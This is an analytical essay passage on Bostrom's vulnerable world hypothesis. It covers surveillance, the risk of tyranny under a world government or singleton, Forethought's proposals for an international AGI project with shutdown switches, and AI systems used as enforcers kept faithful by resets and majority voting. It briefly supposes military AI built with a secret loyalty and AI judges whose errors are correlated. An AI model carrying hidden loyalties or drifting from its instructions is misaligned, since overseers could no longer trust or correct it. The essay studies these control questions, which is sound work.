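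Another possibility is to change people's motives. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many destroyers a new weapon would need to devastate civilisation. It might be one, a thousand or a million. Halving the number of destroyers matters only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If each tenfold range is equally likely, the chance of this is about 10 percent when the possibilities cover three tenfold ranges, and 5 percent when they cover six.

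The other two remedies are extremely effective preventive policing, which would stop individuals and small groups before they could act, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. Global governance could deal with a safe first strike by ordering states to dismantle their weapons and sending inspectors. A pathogen that anyone could make would call for both remedies, because a single state that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom says such a refusal would be unacceptable even if it were meant to protect a constitutional right to privacy. He thinks the two remedies together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. They would do little about surprising strangelets, since a world authority that trusted the same calculations would also approve the experiment.

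A body that could compel every state in such matters would be close to a singleton, although it would not need to make states cooperate on anything else. A superpower that could impose its will on everyone in an emergency would also suffice, and Bostrom notes that it would not necessarily need to act legitimately.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate, to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until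 they are needed for an investigation. Both people and machines would monitor the officers. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names as a reminder that a government could use the system in other ways.

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about 140 dollars a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. The 140 dollars is a price the technology might fall to, not an estimate of its current cost. At that price, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about 1.1 trillion dollars, which was under 1 percent of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries and slightly over 1 percent at market exchange rates. Bostrom expects savings on courts, prisons and ordinary policing to more than cover the cost.

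False alarms would be a larger burden than the financial cost. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be about 8,000 people today. Suppose the software flags all of them and one innocent person in a thousand each year. Officers would investigate eight million innocent people, a thousand for every real plotter. Most would only have a stranger look through their camera for a few minutes. But Bostrom also mentions locking up anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that many people would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter once a few cities had been destroyed.

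Bostrom concludes that the possibility of a black ball gives a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. These include the risks that despots would protect themselves from rebellion, that majorities would force their views on everyone, and that a captured world government would never allow anyone to try an alternative. He makes no overall judgment and does not recommend building the panopticon.

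Bostrom considers building a preventive surveillance system before a specific danger appears and leaving it mostly switched off. He reasons that the system would take many years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. He admits that building it in advance would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", though a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. To make misuse harder, he suggests "structured transparency", under which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and officials see only the information they need.

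Structured transparency would make capture harder but could also make the system less reliable. If five bodies must all approve an urgent search, and each responds in time in 99 percent of cases, the system acts in time in only 95 percent. Requiring approval from any three of the five would raise this to about 99.999 percent, provided their failures were independent. But someone who wanted to misuse the system would then need to control three bodies instead of five.

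### How many people want mass destruction

Very few people want to kill millions of strangers, and most who do would not know how. Terrorist groups usually want something that governments can at least discuss, such as territory, and sects that want the world to end tend to be small. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and a great deal of money, harmed nobody when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. Its nerve gas attack on the city's subway two years later killed just over a dozen people.

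Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* uses "small kills all" to describe the trend that worries Bostrom, in which ever fewer people can cause ever more destruction. Aum's failures show that mass killing was difficult with the methods it had, not that the motive was missing. Bostrom cites both Aum and al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. If a technology made skill and money unnecessary, the number of willing people would matter much more than it does today.

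That number is very uncertain, however, and it matters more for some black balls than for others. If only one person in a billion were willing, there would be about eight such people in the world. Eight home-made nuclear bombs would be horrific but would not kill 15 percent of humanity, whereas with an easy plague, any one of the eight could kill billions. If destroyers are rare enough, their rarity is therefore a fairly good answer to easy nukes, but it is a poor answer to an easy plague.

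### Whether a world authority would raise the total risk

A world authority might create more danger than it removed. Governments have committed most of the worst deliberate mass killings in history, many of them against their own subjects. An authority set up to prevent catastrophe, like one set up to suppress rivals, could easily come to treat its opponents as a threat to the world, and a camera on every citizen would help it become a stable totalitarian regime.

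A global institution that suppressed dangerous technology would also have reasons to develop it. Bostrom suggests that such an institution might keep a nuclear arsenal so that no breakaway region could match it. It might also suppress research that would lead to a defence, since work on vaccines and work on pathogens overlap. Suppose a dangerous invention carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each year until somebody finds an antidote. If this takes 20 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 36 percent, and if it takes ten years, the chance is 60 percent. A ban that delayed the antidote but not the danger would make people less safe. But faster progress everywhere would also bring the dangerous invention sooner, so Bostrom would speed up only the defences, which requires knowing in advance which technologies are defensive.

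Governments with the power to solve a problem may not have the will to do so. Many, for example, subsidise fossil fuels that they could tax. According to Bostrom, effective global governance could easily solve the problem of a safe first strike by forbidding all states to attack, but this follows only because he assumes that the governing institution would be effective.

Bostrom concedes in a note that either remedy could raise the world's total vulnerability. Nobody has the facts to say how likely this is, but the comparison depends a good deal on his definition of devastation, which includes the death of 15 percent of the world's people. Civilisation could recover from that, terrible as it would be, but it might never recover from a permanent tyranny. Suppose a world authority would cut the risk of devastation from 20 percent to 2 percent, and that a permanent tyranny would be ten times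 as bad as the devastation. Creating the authority would then be a mistake if it added more than 1.8 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. The case for the authority is much stronger if the black ball would kill everyone.

### Finding black balls and reducing the number of destroyers

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests two additions to Bostrom's list of remedies. He objects that the urn makes invention look random. A car owner who doesn't know why the engine has failed asks a mechanic, who knows how the parts fit together, rather than replacing every part. Ćirković therefore proposes a map of technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show which inventions depend on which others and where the dangerous ones lie, so that people could avoid them.

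Ćirković points to existing methods for forecasting particular technologies. He answers doubts about the scale of the task with examples of experts who wrongly called something impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. This is a good reason not to dismiss the project. A greater difficulty is that an accurate map of black balls would also help anyone who wanted to find one, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself increase risk in this way. A map also would not stop rival states from pursuing a profitable or powerful invention, so somebody would still have to enforce a decision to leave it alone.

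Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who would want to destroy civilisation. He argues that totalitarianism produces many of them, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution, and she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković warns that if surveillance creeps toward totalitarian rule, it could radicalise more people, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. He suggests deradicalisation programmes and policies that keep societies from becoming more totalitarian.

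A novel is weak evidence about how often this happens. Even if the effect is real, its importance depends on how well the surveillance works. If police stop half of all attacks but their methods double the number of attempts, just as many attacks succeed as before. If they stop 99.9 percent, the number of attempts would have to rise a thousandfold to cancel the benefit. The Ye Wenjie effect is therefore a strong objection to clumsy or partial surveillance, but a much weaker one to a system as effective as Bostrom's would need to be.

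### Surveillance that sees less

In his 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Ben Garfinkel agrees that if people could make nuclear weapons from household materials, preventing their use would probably require very pervasive surveillance. But he questions the common assumption that every gain in security reduces privacy. He gives the example of a police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb. If the officer opens the bag, he sees everything inside. With a trained dog, he opens it only if the dog barks, so most owners keep their privacy and the police still find the bomb. Garfinkel suggests that automating surveillance could likewise make privacy and accountability easier to protect, though he finds parts of this prospect frightening.

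Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose the police want to know which people on a secret list of suspects also appear in a company's customer records. Both sides convert their names into numbers by the same rule. The police raise each of their numbers to a secret power *a* and keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, which makes the step extremely hard to reverse. The company does the same with its own numbers and a secret power *b*. They then exchange results, and each side repeats the step on the other's numbers using its own power. Since (*x*^*a*)^*b* equals (*x*^*b*)^*a*, a name on both lists produces the same final number, and the police learn which suspects are customers. They learn nothing about the other customers except how many there are.

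Such methods work when the police already know what to look for. Dogs can find bombs because explosives have a smell. In Bostrom's easy nukes case the ingredients are glass, metal and a battery, so a dog trained to find them would react to every house. A black ball that nobody has yet drawn is even harder to detect, because the police can't know in advance what to look for.

Governments could also watch dangerous objects instead of people. Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, starts from the possibility that one person's share of the world's resources will someday be enough to destroy it. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Watching objects would let almost everyone keep the privacy they have now, but it works only if the weapon requires something scarce.

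*Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (Leong, 2020), a post on the EA Forum, suggests watching everyone but ignoring every offence below a certain scale. One commenter replied that governments would soon want to use the system against ordinary terrorism and then for other purposes, and that people would behave as though someone were watching them, whatever the rules were. The commenter preferred records of particular purchases, such as those American gun dealers have to keep. Leong answered that such records work decently for guns but might fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or even millions. Whether narrow surveillance is enough therefore depends on how much damage a single failure could do.

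### How many failures each danger allows

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 8,000 would-be destroyers in the world and that each has a one-in-ten chance of making an attempt in any year. That makes about 800 attempts a year. If the police stop 99.9 percent of them, an average of 0.8 a year still succeed, and the chance of at least one success in a given year is 55 percent. If a single success would devastate civilisation, stopping 99.9 percent is not nearly enough. To keep the risk down to 1 percent per century, the police could miss only about one attempt in eight million.

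Even that standard would have to tighten over time, because small risks add up. The economist E. Somanathan (2026), in *Technology is not a free lunch*, models a world in which technology has become powerful enough to destroy the resources that everyone depends on. Unless regulation pushes the probability of this toward zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. The probability also has to fall quickly. If the risk is 1 in 100 in the first century, 1 in 101 in the second and so on, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about half, and it approaches zero as more centuries pass. If the risk is instead 1 in 10², then 1 in 11², then 1 in 12² and so on, the chance of surviving forever is 90 percent.

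Limiting selection can succeed despite many more failures of enforcement. An illegal copy of a digital mind that cares only about growth does almost no harm unless its descendants multiply until they own most of the world or can defend themselves. An authority can therefore tolerate some violators, as long as it removes them faster than they multiply. If their number doubles every *d* days and inspectors come every *T* days, the inspectors have to remove a fraction greater than 1 − 2^(−*T*/*d*) on each visit. The table shows what this would require at different rates of growth.

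| Time violators take to double | Share to remove, yearly visits | Share to remove, monthly visits | Share to remove, daily visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 1 year | 50% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 99.98% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 10 days | all but one in 97 billion | 87.5% | 6.7% |

Inspectors also get several chances to find the same violators. Suppose 800 people a year start an illegal line of copies, and each monthly inspection has a 90 percent chance of finding any given line. The chance that a line escapes six inspections is one in a million, so one would escape about once in 1,250 years. In practice lines would escape more often, because a hiding place that fools one inspector will probably fool the next. Police may also get several chances to stop a plot that takes months to prepare, but they get fewer as the weapon becomes easier to make, and none after somebody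 has used it.

Bostrom also argues that if global warming were worse, dangerous emissions would still build up slowly, governments could punish polluters afterwards, and it would not matter if a few escaped. Limiting selection requires more vigilance, because those who escape can multiply, which polluters usually do not. But a large population of digital minds needs chips, buildings and electricity, and it gets harder to hide as it grows. Inspectors could therefore mostly watch objects, such as chip factories and data centres, without listening to anyone's conversations. Wanting a world authority to limit selection does not justify the panopticon, which would need separate evidence that a weapon anyone could make is coming.

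However, the authority might have to keep up these inspections for much longer, because competition could resume whenever the limits lapsed, whereas a vulnerability closes if someone invents a good enough defence. The faster the copying, the fewer failures the authority could tolerate. If even one line could settle where no inspector could follow, a single failure might be enough to restart competition, and the authority would have to catch nearly every violator before the copying began.

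## How defenders of a singleton answer the charge of tyranny

An authority that had to catch nearly every violator would need enormous power, and critics of world government have long expected such power to end in tyranny. Immanuel Kant warned in the 1790s that a universal monarchy would sink into a soulless despotism and then into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* lists this "tyranny argument" among the reasons a world government might be undesirable even if people could build one. Defenders of a singleton have replied that its role could be very limited, that it could divide its power among many parties, that it could be temporary, and that one may form even if people refuse to build it.

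### A singleton that does very little

Bostrom thinks a singleton need not be a huge bureaucracy that meddles in everything and keeps extending its powers. A superintelligent machine, for example, might guarantee security, enforce a few background conditions and otherwise leave people alone, so that they hardly notice it.

To limit selection, those conditions would have to include some control over copying and growth. A tax might be the least intrusive control. If one bloc grows at 4 percent a year and another at 5, a yearly tax of just under 1 percent on the faster bloc's wealth keeps their relative shares constant. The tax office would need to know each bloc's wealth, but not how its members lived.

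The same tax would be brutal if applied to digital minds. If one lineage doubled every ten days and its rival every eleven, the faster one would grow about ten times as much in a year, and the authority would have to remove about 90 percent of the faster lineage to keep the shares level. If the copies were conscious, seizing the hardware they ran on could amount to mass killing. A decent authority would therefore require permission before anyone made a copy, and to enforce that rule it would have to supervise every computer large enough to run a mind.

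People would also look for a way around whatever the authority measured. If it limited the number of minds, they would build bigger ones, and if it limited chips, they would write more efficient software. If software needed half as much computation each year, the same chips could do about a thousand times as much after a decade. The authority would have to supervise software research too, or its limit on chips would become meaningless.

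The Constitution gives Congress a limited power to regulate commerce between the states, and that power has grown for a similar reason. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that it covered Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than his quota allowed and used the extra on his own farm. One farmer's extra wheat made no difference to the national market, but extra wheat from many farmers would. Small competitive advantages are likewise harmless until they multiply, so even an honest official could find a reason to regulate almost anything.

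Narrow mandates sometimes stay narrow. The Congress of Vienna set up a commission for navigation on the Rhine in 1815, and that is still the commission's job. But it is a limited precedent for a singleton, because the commission has no troops and no state could overtake the others by cheating on river traffic.

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, so it must have troops or something more effective. A minimal singleton has this power too and is minimal only in how much it does, so its subjects depend on its continued restraint. That might be enough if the enforcer were a machine that nobody could redirect. If human officials are in charge, a minimal singleton makes daily life freer but gives little protection against a takeover.

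### A singleton divided inside

Few modern advocates of world government want to abolish states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they generally favour gradual reforms toward a world federation or democracy above the level of the state. The political theorist Luis Cabrera defends institutions above the state partly because people can appeal to them when their own government denies them their rights. In *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020), he discusses activists from the Dalits, the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, who took their complaints to United Nations bodies. On this view, a higher authority is a check on tyranny, at least by states.

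In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney presents a more general theory of how to divide power. His "republican security theory" holds that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, in which no authority restrains armed groups, and hierarchy, in which a single authority commands everyone. He calls the arrangement in between "negarchy", in which the members of a system restrain one another and none of them rules. His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system*, is the American Union from 1787 to 1861.

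In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) applied this to the whole world. He thinks nuclear weapons have made it necessary to leave anarchy behind while blocking the two usual ways of doing so. Large states used to form when one group conquered its neighbours, but a nuclear power is now much easier to destroy than to conquer. States also united against outside enemies, and humanity as a whole has none. Deudney therefore expects a workable world government to consist of binding mutual restraints, without a world state. Under one of his proposals, a global agency would hold part of the nuclear launch codes and release that part only when certain conditions were met.

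An agency that held part of a launch code could prevent a launch but not order one, which is an improvement on an office that commands a supreme army. A similar agency might hold part of the code needed to start a very large data centre. It could refuse permission for mass copying without owning any machines it could misuse. But it would control only equipment built to need the code, so somebody would still have to find and stop people who build equipment that doesn't.

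The American example also had serious faults. In 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 men, and the states had militias, so no president could easily have made himself a dictator. Yet nearly four million people were enslaved under state law, and the division of power helped protect the slaveholders. When eleven states left the Union, they could raise armies large enough to fight for four years.

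A federation meant to limit selection would face this difficulty more acutely, because members strong enough to resist a tyrannical centre may also be strong enough to leave and start competing again. The best design would probably give the centre no force of its own and make each member weaker than the others combined. A member that broke away would then face all the rest, and a would-be tyrant would have to win over most of the members.

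If ten equal members each had a 5 percent chance of falling to a tyrant in some period, and their fates were independent, the chance that six or more would fall together would be about one in 360,000. But their fates would not be independent. If all ten bought their military AI from the same company, and there were a 1 percent chance that the company had given it a secret loyalty, the risk of losing all ten at once would be at least 1 percent. This is presumably one reason MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), recommends that armed forces buy their AI from several suppliers.

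It is harder to say whether internal checks would last without outside rivals. Courts and legislatures restrain governments every day without foreign help, but in a crisis, help has often come from abroad. The English Parliament gained its lasting supremacy over the crown after 1688, when William of Orange, who held office in most of the Dutch provinces, landed with an army and James II fled. In a world federation, another member might intervene as William did, but only if the federation had let it keep an army.

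Bostrom points out that other countries can invade a bad state, set it a better example, take in its emigrants, supply it with inventions or overtake it. He suggests that a good singleton might keep some of these protections by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies, since people, ideas and inventions could still move between them. But it could not let the fastest-growing region overtake the rest, because an authority that limits selection exists to prevent that.

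Critics also find internal variety inadequate because it would not let people leave the singleton itself. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* names three dangers, in order from the most likely to the most serious: less diversity and competition, the loss of any chance to emigrate, and a global despotism. Federal regions would preserve some diversity and competition and let people leave a bad region, but people still could not move out of reach of the central government.

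### A singleton that ends

If nobody can be sure that a world authority will stay good, its founders might give it an expiry date. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill proposes "explicitly temporary commitments", under which any major new law or institution lapses after, say, 20 years unless people renew it. The limit could also be a set amount of computation, which makes sense if machines could fit centuries of thought into a few years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

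MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join a project in which the United States had the largest part. MacAskill thinks this approach suits questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have.

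Intelsat ran satellites, however, and its managers could not force the members to renew. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has considered a much more dangerous kind of temporary rule. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, he argues that some global problems, above all climate change, need a world government, ideally one that answers to an elected world parliament. But he thinks the failures of collective action that make such a government necessary also prevent countries from creating it democratically, and that time is short. He concludes that we have to examine global despotism as a last resort. He has since advocated it as a stage on the way to global democracy, while admitting that we can only hope for the second stage.

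Tännsjö's despot would have to give up power that nobody could take from him. Rome had a version of this office. For centuries, the Romans appointed a dictator in emergencies for at most six months, and he stepped down when his task was done. The limit failed in the first century BC, after soldiers came to depend on their own generals for land and pay. Sulla took the office without a time limit, although he later resigned, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

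Modern emergency powers have usually outlived their purpose more quietly. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept renewing it until 2012. Every US president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the national emergency over Iran that Carter declared in 1979, although by law such emergencies end after a year unless the president extends them. Britain reintroduced income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament still renews it annually.

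Officials who hold such powers usually know most about the danger and advise on whether it has passed. They can argue that a quiet period shows the powers are working, or that a disaster shows they need more. Expiry dates do sometimes end such powers. Several surveillance powers that Congress granted after the attacks of September 2001 lapsed in 2020, when legislators could not agree to extend them. But Congress could let them lapse because the agencies using them did not control Congress. Expiry dates protect people only if somebody outside the authority can enforce them, and under a singleton there might be nobody in that position.

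Renewal votes create a further problem when the authority's purpose is to limit selection, because competition returns as soon as the limits lapse. If an authority faces a vote every 20 years and has a 95 percent chance of winning each one, it has only about an 8 percent chance of winning all fifty votes in its first thousand years. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need about a 99.8 percent chance of winning each vote. Such a safe vote might still be useful if voters rejected the authority exactly when it had gone bad, but voters who nearly always say yes may not notice that it has.

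Temporary rule is therefore better suited to a transition. It might restrain competitors for a few decades while people worked out treaties or defences that could last without a ruler. If they found none, they would have to choose between renewing the ruler's authority and letting competition resume.

### A singleton nobody agreed to

All of this assumes that people can choose whether to have a singleton. *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is the best-known argument that they may not have that choice for long. Moloch, a god to whom parents in the ancient Near East supposedly sacrificed their children, is Alexander's name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value and leaves nobody better off. He argues, much as Bostrom does, that one decent society could not isolate itself from this competition, but he concedes that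 people would depend on the whims of anyone able to end it. He calls the choice a hard trade-off.

Alexander nevertheless favors a singleton. He thinks an AI able to improve itself might quickly get far enough ahead to suppress all competition permanently. Since someone is likely to build such an AI anyway, he wants it to share human values and tend the universe for their sake, as a "gardener".

A singleton can be tyrannical even without a central authority. Bostrom counts some self-enforcing codes as singletons, and one of his examples suggests that such a code can be as cruel as a dictator. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the system, but it survives because disobedience is fatal.

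Alexander also suggests that a monarch faces no competition, having already won it. Selectorate theory implies that any monarch who still needs generals and officials does face competition.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander treats people as entirely selfish, and that kindness can prevail if they are only 95 percent selfish. This is a fair criticism of some of his examples, since people do organise to protect fisheries and shame people who cheat. It is weaker against selection over long periods, which can change how many competitors are kind.

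Others doubt that a single winner would emerge. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that a mind may be unable to unify itself rationally, even in theory, so self-improving machines would form an ecosystem of competing life with no single ruler. Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives more concrete reasons: more intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are close together. If these critics are right, an accidental singleton is less likely, but the unrestrained competition that Alexander feared remains.

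Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form. He says better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make this easier, while widespread encryption could make centralised control harder. His strongest argument for creating a singleton early, by agreement, is that it could divide the benefits more fairly. Otherwise, a state or small group that gained a decisive technological lead might take most of the world's resources and become a singleton on its own terms.

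The strength of this reply depends on how likely each outcome is. If a race has a 60 percent chance of producing a single winner, and half of such winners would be tyrants, refusing an agreed singleton leaves a 30 percent risk of tyranny. An agreed singleton with a 10 percent risk would be much safer. If the critics are right and the chance of a single winner is only 10 percent, refusing leaves a 5 percent risk, and building the agreed singleton would raise it to 10 percent.

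Agreement might also come too late. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and that another catastrophe could win support for a singleton. Deudney once expected the use of a nuclear weapon to bring about this kind of reform, but by 2016 he was less confident and feared that it would lead to more arms races and further use.

### The first AGI project as a world government

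*AGI and World Government*, one of several notes Forethought published in January 2026 on how a race might end, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. If the project can make its systems obey, somebody has to decide whom or what they obey, and the obvious answer is the project's own board. If AGI leads rapidly to superintelligence, the project could automate almost the entire economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would then decide what happened to the world, even if it decided to hand power back.

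Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders. A private company is the least likely to reach this position, since its government could watch it and take it over. Other countries could resist a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but they would have more trouble resisting a coalition that included the chipmakers.

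Forethought argues that if this outcome is a serious possibility, it becomes more desirable for several democratic governments to run the project together under an interim agreement, because the others could oppose any member that turned authoritarian. Including every country would be harder to arrange and might raise the risk of tyranny. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Countries left out should get large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty, so they have less reason to attack it or steal its systems. Forethought presents these only as reasons to prefer such features and accepts that other considerations could outweigh them.

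Under the proposal, each country would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more, so that no country could win control by mass-producing digital citizens. But the shares could come to look absurd as real populations changed.

MacAskill sets out the full plan, an "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively thinks it is feasible and better than the realistic alternatives, though it has drawbacks compared with each.

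| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages of an international project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | No single country has as much power; more legitimacy; perhaps a longer lead, with more time to pause | More bureaucracy, which could cause mistakes or delay; more people who could leak secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing; more time to deal with dangerous systems; perhaps better security | More concentrated power, with more scope for abuse; less innovation |
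| A global project under the United Nations | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; China is less likely to join, which could mean a race or a conflict |

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures resemble Deudney's shared launch codes, and MacAskill includes them mainly to stop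 the United States from taking the project over.

The voting rules offer less protection. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, enough to decide most questions alone. The other founders would together hold 15 percent, and the plan reserves 10 percent for countries that follow the rules. Later members could buy the other 23 percent, but companies that did so would get no votes. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought all 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two-thirds. The requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree would then be the only check in the voting rules, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits it.

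Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) deliberately proposes that other countries share control over only a few decisions, because this makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the project might be too powerful for anyone to bargain with, so its members would need to keep the shutdown switches working until the new terms took effect.

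MacAskill himself is hesitant because nobody has tried such a regime, it might make worse decisions, and it could concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. Forethought describes the series as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to continue it. The plan is most persuasive as an alternative to control by one government. If several companies and countries would otherwise stay roughly level, it could create the concentration of power it is meant to prevent.

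### What the defence concedes

Bostrom grants the central charge that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. He accepts that it might then last permanently if surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent any challenge from within. He also accepts that a singleton could waste a great deal on bureaucracy, and that trying to impose one by force on a divided world could be disastrous. He thinks that if the disadvantages outweighed the benefits, enlightened resistance might reduce the chance of one forming.

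Defenders accept that a singleton could become an irreversible tyranny, but they argue that good design can make this unlikely and that the alternatives may be worse. The design has to be extraordinarily good, because even a tiny risk in each century adds up. Dividing control of force is the only safeguard that might let people remove a bad authority, but it also makes the authority less able to suppress competitors. Defenders who want a singleton strong enough to limit selection permanently therefore need an enforcer that nobody can corrupt, and no human office has ever met that standard.

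## AI systems as enforcers of fixed rules

AI systems might be able to meet that standard. People would write a constitution, train the systems to pursue its aims, and give them the means to enforce it. Unlike human guardians, a well-made AI system would not take bribes, grow old or compete for promotion. It would still be a very powerful central authority, but it would have no ambitious officials to take it over from inside.

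Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* has the most detailed account of how such an enforcer could stay faithful to its instructions. It covers whether this is feasible and leaves aside whether anyone should build one. The enforcer's instructions could range in breadth from a permanent ban on certain weapons, to a limit on how fast anyone may copy digital minds, to a requirement to keep all future decisions democratic.

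### Keeping the constitution unchanged

A written constitution leaves out most of what its founders thought. The writers of the Bible, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have made of a technology they never imagined. Forethought therefore suggests storing minds as well as text. An AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length before the constitution took effect, and later generations could ask it about new ones.

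The stored AI system would be a very large file, and engineers already know how to keep files intact. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority version wherever they differ. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that at least two copies out of three go wrong is about three in a trillion. Calculations can be protected the same way if several machines run each step and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so protecting even enormous calculations is practical.

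These methods work only if failures are independent, so the institution would have to keep its copies far apart.

Even a perfect copy can change once it is running, because it has to learn about the world to be useful. Nobody knows whether an advanced AI system's goals would be separate from the rest of its thinking. Human goals seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, which experience can alter. A goal also depends on the concepts in it. If an enforcer's idea of a "person" changed, the meaning of its rule against harming persons would change too, even though the constitution's text stayed the same.

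Forethought's main answer to this is for the institution to reset a system after each short task, returning it to a state the institution had already tested thoroughly. An AI inspector of data centres could start every visit from the same state, so nobody could win it over gradually. Research and other long tasks need more memory, so the systems doing them would have supervisors that spent much less time on the subject and had to approve every new design.

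When a new kind of case arose, the institution would brief several fresh copies of the original system in different ways and have them discuss it. A copy that knew little about recent events could also question one that knew more. If the first concluded that the second was about to break a rule the founders never wanted broken, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future.

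The other systems would then follow the copies' ruling. If each machine interpreted the constitution for itself, the machines might disagree and even fight one another. Forethought accepts that central interpretation creates a single point of failure, and suggests several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts on a ruling.

Forethought also acknowledges that constantly resetting and testing AI systems could seriously wrong them if they were conscious. The authority could then depend on large numbers of joyless workers, even though it was founded to prevent a future of such workers.

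### Majority votes and shared flaws

Another safeguard is majority voting, which Forethought proposes as a way to remove drift that is effectively random. If five judges each err 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err. The chance of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. But the judges might also share a flaw, such as a misunderstanding from their common training, that occasionally makes all of them wrong at once. The last column of the table adds a 2 percent chance of this in each case.

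| Judges | Wrong majority, independent errors only | Wrong majority, with a shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Adding judges quickly removes the independent errors, but the total error rate can never fall below the 2 percent caused by the shared flaw. In a thousand important cases, that flaw would lead the judges to make about twenty unanimous wrong decisions.

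Current AI models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two answers and checked their choices against trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By a standard formula, a panel of *n* judges is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models *ρ* was 0.56, so the panel was worth about 1.4 independent judges.

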